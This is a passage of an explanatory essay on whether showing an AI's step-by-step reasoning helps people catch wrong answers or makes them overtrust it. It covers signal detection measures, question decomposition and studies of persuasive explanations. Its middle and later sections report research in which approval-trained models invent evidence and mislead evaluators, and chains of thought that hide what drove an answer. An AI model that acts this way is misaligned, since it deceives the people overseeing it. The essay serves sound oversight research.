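# Does showing an AI's step-by-step reasoning help people judge its answers, or make them trust it too much?

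## What evaluators are shown and how their judgment is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers first asked for these steps because they improved the answers. AI companies now show users some version of them, and many users treat them as reasons to believe or doubt the answer. Here, an evaluator is the person who must decide whether an AI's answer is right. Displayed reasoning is any reasoning text or diagram shown with the answer, whether or not it reflects how the model got there.

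Some people think that seeing an AI's reasoning helps evaluators catch errors they would otherwise miss. Others think it mainly makes answers more believable, including wrong ones. Still others think the effect depends on how much time and effort an evaluator needs to verify an answer or a step. Experiments can help decide between these views only if they measure something on which the views differ.

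### One wrong answer, four displays

A shop takes 25% off an $80 jacket, then adds 10% sales tax to the reduced price. Suppose an AI is asked how much change a customer gets from $100, and it answers $32. The reduced price is $60 and the tax is $6, so the correct change is $34.

An evaluator who gets the bare answer sees "$32" and nothing else, and has to solve the problem to check it.

A chain of thought is reasoning written as a sequence of steps in prose before the final answer:

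> The discount is 25% of $80, which is $20, so the jacket costs $60. Sales tax at 10% comes to $8. The customer pays $68 and gets $32 in change.

The mistake is in the second sentence, and an evaluator who asks "10% of what?" will find it.

A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the chain, and many commercial products show this instead of the full text:

> I applied the discount, added sales tax and subtracted the total from $100.

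This summary fits the right solution as well as it fits the wrong one. A longer summary might have kept the $8, so what the summarizer leaves out matters a lot.

Question decomposition splits a question into subquestions, answers each, and combines the subanswers. A subquestion tree displays the result, with each subanswer under the question it helps to answer:

- How much change does the customer get? $32
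  - How much does the customer pay? $68
    - What is the price after the discount? $60
    - How much is the sales tax? $8

The evaluator can check the $8 separately, but must reread the question to see which price the shop taxes. If the subquestion had read "How much is 10% tax on $60?", the $8 would immediately look wrong.

Real chains are much messier than this one. In an example from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1 works through an integral in several hundred words, derives the same symmetry rule twice, and ends with remarks about output formatting. The summary, written by a second model, takes a few lines. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace, which is the text a model generates, from the representation, which is the form in which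 a user sees it. The paper compares six representations. Least-to-Most is the closest to a subquestion tree, but it breaks a problem into a list of subproblems and solves them in order.

The reasoning a model displays may not reflect how it reached its answer. Lim and colleagues cite evidence that a chain of thought can misrepresent the factors that determined a model's output, and Palod and colleagues cite findings of only a loose link between correct reasoning and a correct answer. Evaluators can still check whether the reasoning supports the answer, but they should not assume that it records the model's computation.

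### What trust ratings and agreement rates miss

The easiest question to ask evaluators is whether they trust the AI, usually on a seven-point scale. But a trust rating can go up because a display helped someone catch mistakes, or because it was well written. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Helpfulness ratings can also be misleading. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted the most wrong answers when they saw the explanations that participants most often called helpful.

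Agreement rates measure behavior, usually by dividing the number of decisions that match the AI's by the total number of decisions (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023). But as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, evaluators can match the AI without relying on it, because they may have reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore ask for the evaluator's own answer first and count how often people switch to the AI's. This is better, but it still combines switches from wrong to right with switches from right to wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe how Schemmer and colleagues address this by separately counting how often people give up a wrong first answer for the AI's right one and how often they keep a right first answer when the AI is wrong.

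Tests should also measure whether evaluators leave correct output alone, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must score this together with error-catching. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

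### Acceptance, discrimination and accuracy

This calls for two percentages. Right-answer acceptance, H, is the share of correct AI answers that evaluators accept. Wrong-answer acceptance, F, is the share of incorrect AI answers that they accept, and a high F is overreliance. The letters come from signal detection theory, the psychology of telling a signal from noise, where they stand for hits and false alarms. (From here on, "false alarm" has a different meaning: flagging an error in reasoning that contains none.)

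Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought this theory to the job of overseeing AI outputs. In its standard form, the theory assumes that each answer leaves the evaluator with some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The evaluator accepts any answer whose impression clears a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises H and F together. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations, and it stays the same wherever the threshold sits:

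d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An evaluator who accepts wrong answers as often as right ones has a d' of zero, however trusting or suspicious they are.

Accuracy also depends on p, the share of the AI's answers that are right:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The first term covers right answers that evaluators accept, and the second covers wrong answers that they reject.

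Here is an invented example with two displays, A and B.

| Display | H | F | d' | Agreement with the AI at p = 50% | Accuracy at p = 50% | Accuracy at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | 55% | 55% | 59% |
| Display A | 75% | 65% | 0.29 | 70% | 55% | 71% |
| Display B | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | 55% | 70% | 74% |

Display A raises both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) by 15 points. Discrimination barely changes, so evaluators have mostly become readier to say yes. Display B raises H by 15 points and lowers F by 15, which roughly quadruples d'. When the AI is right half the time, A adds nothing to accuracy and B adds 15 points. The agreement rate, however, rises by 15 points under A and stays the same under B, so judging the displays by agreement would favor the wrong one.

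At p = 90%, display A, which is merely persuasive, now raises accuracy from 59% to 71%, close to what B achieves. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right, and evaluators with display A accept 135 more of those than evaluators with no reasoning. They also accept 15 more of the 100 wrong ones. This is a large gain in accuracy, but it is only worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does less than nine times the harm of rejecting a right one. That condition probably holds for a question about the price of a jacket, but may not for one about a drug dose. An evaluator who accepted every answer would be 90% accurate, better than with either display, but would catch no errors.

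Something similar happens with real data. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. Simply taking more of the AI's advice would have made people more accurate, with no improvement in their ability to tell good advice from bad. (One caution about comparing numbers across papers: Berger and colleagues calculate H and F only over cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Rates over all answers will usually be higher, since they include answers the evaluator agreed with from the start.)

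Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, draw a related distinction in terms of payoffs. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the real person does, but picks the best occasions for it. The gap between their payoffs is the loss from poor discrimination. The loss from relying on the AI too little or too much is what the ideal decision-maker could still gain by following it more or less often. The two losses have different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is might fix the second, but it wouldn't help them spot which answers are wrong.

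### Why experiments often make the AI wrong half the time

Many experiments fix p near 50%. Palod and colleagues, for instance, gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. They reason that if the AI were nearly perfect, people who trusted every answer would usually be right, so every display would look good. A high p also makes F hard to estimate, because at p = 90% a participant who judges eight answers will see fewer than one wrong answer on average. At p = 50%, the accuracy formula reduces to ½ + (H − F)/2, so a display that raises H and F by the same amount doesn't change accuracy.

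A test set in which half the answers are correct is less realistic, because people mostly use AI systems that are right much more often than that. Some measures also change drastically with p even when evaluators behave the same way. Palod and colleagues, for example, report what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For display A in the example, false trust would be 46% at p = 50% and 9% at p = 90%, with identical H and F. A false trust figure measured at p = 50% therefore needs to be recalculated before it is applied to a more accurate model.

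The table above assumes that H and F hold steady as errors become rarer, but they may not. The best evidence comes from a different field, visual search, in which people look for a weapon in a baggage scan or a tumor in an X-ray. Laboratory studies there also typically put a target in half the images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people become much less willing to report one (a very large standardized shift of 1.80). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly.

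If evaluators of AI answers behave the same way, they would accept more answers, both right and wrong, from a very accurate model. If display B kept its d' of 1.06 but evaluators became lenient enough for F to reach 50%, H would rise to about 86% and accuracy at p = 90% to about 82%, but evaluators would accept 50 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 35. This is only an analogy, since searching an image differs from following an argument. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which chatbot users often do not, and there were signs that small studies had inflated the average. Still, a low F measured in an experiment where half the answers are right would probably rise with a model that is right 90% of the time.

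Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as AI systems improve, their mistakes become rarer but harder to detect, because the surrounding outputs are more convincing. If so, d' would fall as p rises, and no formula can correct for that in advance.

A low p can also arise in real use, because some systems handle the easy cases automatically and send people only the ones where the AI is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 such items, and the AI was right on 46 of them, which makes p about 38%. At that rate, display A would lower accuracy from 54% with no reasoning to 50%, while display B would raise it to 69%. The relevant p is therefore the AI's accuracy on the cases people are asked to judge, which can be far below its overall accuracy.

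### Natural and planted errors

The wrong answers in these experiments come from natural errors, which a model made on its own, or planted errors, which researchers inserted into sound reasoning. Palod and colleagues used natural errors, taking DeepSeek R1's wrong answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

Planting errors gives researchers much more control. Lim and colleagues wanted to compare the same problems across six formats, and they could not rely on natural errors to appear in all six. They generated reasoning with GPT-5 and kept only the 27 of 140 problems on which every format led to the right answer. They then chose nine of these and made 42 flawed traces, each with exactly one incorrect calculation or premise. Because they knew where each error was, they could test error localization, which means naming the step where the reasoning goes wrong. *Critical or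 Compliant?* (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and invented facts, and also included error-free chains, which show how often people flag errors that are not there.

Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) offers a rare direct check. After planting calculation errors in solutions to math problems, the researchers examined 74 wrong chains of reasoning that GPT-4 had produced by itself. Seven contained a calculation error of the planted kind that carried through the later steps. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that such errors occur naturally, which is fair, but they appeared in under 10% of the chains, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

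The jacket problem shows why the difference could matter. A researcher might plant an error by changing 25% of $80 from $20 to $25, and anyone who redoes the calculation will catch it. The AI's arithmetic is correct, since 10% of $80 is $8, but the shop taxes the reduced price, and the evaluator has to reread the question to notice that. A display that makes arithmetic easy to check could do very well in an experiment with planted arithmetic errors and still leave evaluators accepting the AI's answer of $32.

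## The view that decomposition makes errors easier to find

An evaluator who doesn't know whether a customer should get $32 in change can still see that 10% tax on $60 is not $8. Supporters of question decomposition generalize from examples like this. They argue that if an AI breaks a hard question into easy ones, people may find errors in the subanswers that they would miss in the whole answer.

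The argument grew out of research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method for tasks that no single person can do or judge, such as making economic policy. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of an AI answer them, and the person combines the subanswers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant for slightly harder questions.

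The research nonprofit Ought pursued the same idea under the name factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* defines this as breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks" and calls it a prerequisite for making a language model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise easily.

Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, made the argument about human checking most directly, in a talk on delegating open-ended questions. In his example, you ask experts whether to have laser eye surgery, and they care only about the score you give their answers. One says no, because the risks outweigh the benefits. Another says yes, because the surgery will pay for itself over ten years. You can't tell which answer is better, and you don't know enough to follow the experts' full reasoning. But if you asked which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, you could read the posts and judge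 the answers. Stuhlmüller's plan is to use subquestions to connect questions you can't judge to ones you can.

Ought tried this with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. A judge who hasn't read the article must decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert who has read it tries to help the judge, and another tries to mislead them. The misleading expert cites a television show whose presenters built a boat from the same material. After a few subquestions, the judge is comparing two quotations, which is easy even for someone who knows nothing about ships, because one of them shows that the presenters doubted the material would work for a full-sized carrier.

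### What has to be true for this to work

The argument has four premises:

- A wrong conclusion rests on at least one wrong step.
- A step is easier to judge than the whole answer.
- People can judge the steps independently.
- The display contains every step that matters.

In deductive reasoning, a wrong conclusion requires a wrong step, as long as combining the subanswers also counts as a step. If a jacket costs $60 and the tax is $6, the change from $100 has to be $34. Advice about surgery is different, because true facts about cost and risk may make a recommendation likely to be right without guaranteeing it. Studies of wrong answers whose visible steps all look correct test the premise that a wrong conclusion requires a wrong step.

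The claim that steps are easier to judge has the most intuitive support. Ought compares it to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers came to expect to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules well. Some experiments test whether steps also help people judge AI output, by comparing subquestion trees with prose, or reasoning with no reasoning. Others vary expertise and time to test whom steps help and under what conditions.

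How independent the steps must be depends on who checks them. One evaluator who reads the whole tree can return to the original question when a step looks odd. In factored evaluation, different people each judge one step without seeing the rest, and someone combines their verdicts, so each step has to make sense on its own. Studies of isolated judgment, including Ought's (2020) claim-tree experiment, test this stricter version of the argument.

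Evaluators can do least about the premise that the steps shown are complete. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought can mislead readers about a model's actual reasoning. Experiments with omitted steps test whether people notice the gaps.

### Three formats, and what separates them

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* that the process behind an output is often easier to evaluate than the output itself. They compared three ways for a model to write out that process when answering questions such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

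With a chain of thought, an evaluator would read a sentence or two of prose, such as "The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, so the answer is yes."

With chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes a subquestion, answers it, and moves on to the next, all in one continuous text. The evaluator would see a list:

- When did The Shins form? 1996
- When did Paramore form? 2004

Factored decomposition produces a list that looks the same to an evaluator, but by a different procedure. The model first writes its subquestions. It then answers each one in a separate context, a fresh session that contains the subquestion but not the original question. If a subquestion depends on an earlier one, the model first inserts the earlier subanswer into it. Once the model has enough subanswers, it reads the whole list and answers the original question.

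In the jacket problem, answering each subquestion in a separate context would rule out a vague one like "How much is the sales tax?", because nobody could answer it without a price. But the model might still use the wrong price and ask, "How much is 10% tax on $80?" The answer, $8, would be correct even though the subquestion was wrong, so evaluators have to check the questions as well as the answers.

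Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured a model's behavior without using human evaluators. They tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now very old, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They were mainly interested in faithfulness, or how far the displayed reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
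|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

For the planted mistakes, the researchers had the model corrupt one step, rewrite the rest of the reasoning from there, and then answer. With a chain of thought, the answer stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Decomposition tied the answer more closely to the steps. An evaluator who finds a mistake in a chain of thought therefore learns less about the answer than they might think. In some of these cases, however, the model may have recovered in a later step, which would count in its favor.

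In the suggested-answer test, the researchers added a line in which the user leaned toward a wrong option. This lowered accuracy in all three formats, and the researchers never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion, so an evaluator who read every step would not have found the cause of the error. Factored decomposition lost the least accuracy, presumably because the suggestion wasn't in the contexts where the model answered the subquestions. Chain-of-thought decomposition lost more than ordinary prose, so the protection on this test seems to have come from the separate contexts rather than from the question-and-answer layout alone. Stuhlmüller similarly describes keeping steps apart as a way to make the displayed steps complete and causally responsible for the conclusion.

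### The arithmetic of checking steps

If the four premises hold, how well should step-by-step checking work? Suppose an answer has n steps, and a wrong answer has exactly one bad step. An evaluator flags a bad step with probability d and a good step with probability f, which is the rate of false alarms. (This d is not the discrimination measure d'.) They judge each step independently and accept the answer only if they flag nothing. Right-answer acceptance, H, and wrong-answer acceptance, F, are then:

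H = (1 − f)ⁿ

F = (1 − d)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

The evaluator accepts a right answer if they flag none of its n correct steps, and accepts a wrong answer if they miss the incorrect step and flag none of the other n − 1.

Suppose a person checks six-step solutions, catching 70% of bad steps and wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. They would accept a right answer 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the time, and a wrong answer with one bad step 0.3 × 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the time. That gives a d' (a measure of how well they tell the two apart) of 1.36, so a person who misses three bad steps in ten can still do a decent job of telling right answers from wrong ones.

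Longer answers are harder, even if the evaluator is just as good at judging each step:

| Steps | H | F | d' | Accuracy when half the answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | 83% |
| 3 | 86% | 27% | 1.68 | 79% |
| 6 | 74% | 23% | 1.36 | 75% |
| 12 | 54% | 17% | 1.05 | 68% |
| 20 | 36% | 11% | 0.85 | 62% |

The evaluator accepts fewer wrong answers as the number of steps grows, but only because more steps produce more false alarms, some of which occur in answers that happen to be wrong. The evaluator gets no better at catching the bad step, and at 20 steps rejects nearly two thirds of the right answers.

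If d falls instead, H stays the same and F rises. With six steps and f at 5%, lowering d from 50% to 30% raises F from 39% to 54%. When d is also 5%, evaluators accept wrong answers as often as right ones.

So splitting an answer into smaller steps helps only if those steps are easier to judge. An evaluator who went from six steps to twelve would have to cut false alarms from 5% to about 2.5% per step just to keep H at 74%. If d stayed at 70%, F would still be about 23%, no better than before. If the smaller steps also raised d to 90%, F would drop to about 8%. Proponents of decomposition are relying on something like this second case.

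Rejecting an answer whenever one step is flagged also discards many right answers when the AI is usually right. At 90% accuracy, checking 1,000 answers in six steps each would flag about 238 right ones and 77 wrong ones, so roughly three quarters of the flagged answers would be right. In practice, a flag could prompt a second look rather than a rejection, which would recover many right answers but take more time. The formula also treats a reader's judgments of different steps as independent, when they tend to be correlated. A suspicious reader may flag several steps of one answer, and someone who has misunderstood the question may miss the bad step however often they reread it.

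### Evidence from people repairing programs

Some of the best evidence for the view from studies of people comes from programming. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked 30 Python programmers to fix faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. Some saw the original program, and others saw a version that an AI had split into smaller functions, each with its own subtask. The researchers checked that both versions gave the same outputs, so that splitting the program did not also fix its errors.

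With decomposition, the share of programs that non-experts fully repaired rose from 30.0% to 63.3%, and the share for experts rose from 56.7% to 90%. Non-experts also reached the same partial score in 12 minutes rather than 40. Decomposition helped them very little on problems that had taken them under 25 minutes, but a lot on the hard ones. We would expect this pattern if decomposition helps by making a large program manageable.

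The way the AI split the program mattered too. Wen and colleagues' system, trained on records of earlier repairs, did better than both a basic prompt and a mechanical rule that turned every loop and condition into its own function. In one case it gave two special cases their own named functions, and people quickly realized that a third was missing. A good decomposition can sometimes expose an omission as well as a wrong step. But when people guessed which of two decompositions would make repair easier, they were right 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

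Two features of the study limit what it shows about evaluating answers. The programmers could run the code on test inputs, which readers of a prose argument can't do. Every program was also faulty, so the study could show better detection but not measure false alarms. By the arithmetic above, if smaller pieces made people more suspicious and f rose from 5% to 15%, they would accept a correct six-step answer only 38% of the time.

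### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that hard problems often don't split into pieces that people can solve separately. He accepts that some do, as assembly lines show, but argues that a general method fails if even one part of a problem can't be split.

His evidence is mostly from ordinary work. He expects that a business owner who knows what they want and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who is also an expert on contracts. He also cites an Ought experiment in which people took turns at a mathematical programming puzzle, with about five minutes each and a shared document for notes. A participant told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in five minutes. An engineer with similar doubts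 adds that the best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which nobody will think of if they can see only the laser.

Defenders reply that companies are a poor guide. Employees have their own interests, while copies of one AI model could share a goal. Defenders also argue that a procedure for dividing up work takes as much work to design for ten copies as for a million, so it could be far more elaborate than anything an office uses. They think the people in the puzzle relay might have done much better with a good procedure. Wentworth accepts the argument about procedures but wants someone to test it on people. He is less persuaded by the argument about shared goals, because he has seen plenty of coordination problems in 20-person startups where everyone basically wanted the same thing.

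Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They reply that the trained AI can discard the decomposition and solve the problem in its own way. That may answer the objection to the training method, but an evaluator still needs steps to read. If the AI solved the problem as a whole, it may have made up the displayed subquestions afterward.

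A better reply, for evaluators, is that checking an answer is different from solving the problem. The people in Wentworth's examples had to produce a solution without seeing the whole problem. In the Habakkuk experiment, the experts had read the whole article, and only the judge had to work piece by piece. Checking only requires that the answer can be broken into steps the evaluator can judge, and that the AI can find those steps. By late 2019, Ought had switched from experiments that split up tasks to ones that split up the evaluation of an expert's work.

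This reply answers only part of the objection. Someone who inspects only the laser will approve it if it works well, even if the design needed a different algorithm. The fault is in how the parts fit together, so the step that combines them may be as hard to judge as the original question. Stuhlmüller's eye surgery example has this problem. Its last subquestion is what to decide, given how the options compare, and he counts it among the questions a person can't judge directly. He proposes to break it down further, but Wentworth doubts that this process ends in steps a person can judge. Stuhlmüller said that Ought still had to find out which sorts of questions the method reliably works for, "if any".

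## The view that displayed reasoning mainly persuades

Breaking an answer into steps can only help evaluators who check the steps. According to a second view, most evaluators don't, and instead take the presence of reasons, their number and how well they read as signs that the answer is right. Wrong answers can also come with long, well-written reasons, so showing reasoning would make evaluators more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Someone in a hurry might see a discount, a tax and a subtraction in a sensible order in the chain of thought for the $80 jacket, and accept $32.

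### Reasons that contain no information

The most famous evidence for this view is an experiment at a university copying machine, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter asked 120 people for permission to copy first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, since everyone using the machine has to make copies. Langer and her coauthors called this placebic information. The favor was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

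| Favor | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favor was small, but had no effect when the favor was large. The researchers concluded that people respond to the form of a request when agreeing is a minor inconvenience, and think about its content when the inconvenience is greater. If so, empty reasoning should be most persuasive to evaluators who have little at stake.

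The result is much less certain than its fame suggests. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that the small-favor groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the 33-point gap between no reason and an empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. The theory also depends on that gap being bigger for small favors than for large ones, and the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 19 points. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more studies at copying machines and did not reproduce the original result. People complied less when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening.

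In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software. Thirty people used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw empty ones, such as a statement that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Trust ratings were similar for empty and real explanations, though six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations and three did after empty ones.

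Larger studies have had conflicting results. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), which had hundreds of participants, people changed their answers more when the AI gave an explanation, but not necessarily more when the explanation was good. People paired with a poor AI did pay more attention to the quality of the explanations. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but bogus explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won, and fewer of them followed the AI than in a group given no explanation. Empty explanations probably persuade some people some of the time, but it isn't safe to assume that any explanation will.

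### Fluency and length

Fluent text may persuade readers by making them feel that they understand. They can follow every sentence of an argument and mistake that for having checked it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators judged arguments about a reading passage, written by a model before and after it was trained to win approval. Both versions tended to make up evidence. But when the earlier version was wrong, it often contradicted itself, in one case defending answer A at the start and answer B by the end, and evaluators noticed. The later version stuck to one answer, and evaluators accepted many more of its mistakes. In one argument it invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. This only loosely supports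 a fluency effect, because training changed what the arguments claimed as well as how smoothly they read.

Readers may also treat a long or detailed explanation as a sign of care. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people making loan decisions rated their trust in the AI at 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with a contextual one and 4.22 with an interactive one. However, interactive explanations differ from basic ones in more than length, and trust ratings don't show whether the trust was appropriate. In a study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), hybrid explanations raised self-reported trust in the first of two experiments, but no type of explanation made trust more appropriate in either.

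Training also provides some suggestive evidence. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned from upvotes on a question-and-answer site and began to write longer, worse answers, apparently because the upvotes rewarded length.

### The founding result, from before reasoning models

The standard reference for this view, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), is now dated. Its AI was a text classifier that output an answer and a confidence score but wrote no reasoning.

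Earlier studies had concluded that explanations made people more accurate. But the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so persuading them to accept its answers would have been enough to improve their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

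Some participants worked alone, while others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for reviews and an argument of up to two sentences for LSAT questions. In the basic version, the explanation supported only the AI's answer.

On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate with the AI's answer and confidence. Adding the basic explanation gave 88%, which was not a significant change. But people who saw the explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Because a beer review has only two possible labels, right-answer acceptance (H) and wrong-answer acceptance (F) must both have gone up. The LSAT questions showed the same pattern.

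On book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes early and stopped relying on it.

The LSAT task is the closest to displayed reasoning because participants read arguments in prose. A researcher wrote the arguments for wrong options in the same tone as those for right ones, and about as concisely, so participants had to judge the content. But the arguments were short, and their writer knew which option each had to defend. A chain of thought, by contrast, can contain the mistake behind a wrong answer, or signs that the model was unsure. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test such reasoning directly.

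### Training a model to win approval

Developers train many chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This training rewards correct answers only to the extent that raters can recognize them.

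If p is again the share of answers that are right, the share that raters approve is:

approval = pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose half the answers are right, and people approve 75% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 55%. If the model improves so that 60% of its answers are right, approval rises to 59%. If its wrong answers instead become more convincing, so that people approve 45% of them, approval rises to 60%. Training will favor whichever change is easier, and on hard questions it may be easier to convince people than to be right.

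Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read in full. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on test inputs. The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing two easy tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on easy tests.

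| Task | Training signal | Time limit | F before training | F after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easy tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the resulting models misled people far less often.

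Evaluators saw an argument both times, though of different kinds, so these figures don't show how people would have judged the answers alone.

A later partial rerun casts serious doubt on the training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model couldn't have identified it anyway, because it was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. Training under those conditions could teach the model little besides how to sound convincing.

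Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer model and chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy slipped, as it had in the original setup. That pattern was also absent when they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation.

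The rerun weakens the claim about ordinary training much more than the claim about people. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, regardless of how the model came to write those arguments. We don't know how often normal training produces such a model. The broken setup may also resemble the case that worries safety researchers most, where a question is too hard for the model to answer and for the rater to check.

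Designers can create the same pressure without training the AI, by choosing the explanations users like best. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on explainable AI provides ideal conditions for deceptive explanations to develop.

### Explanations written to deceive

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with bare answers in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Their 589 participants rated how true a news headline was on a scale of 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a reason, which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote by completing the sentence "This is true because..." or "This is false because...".

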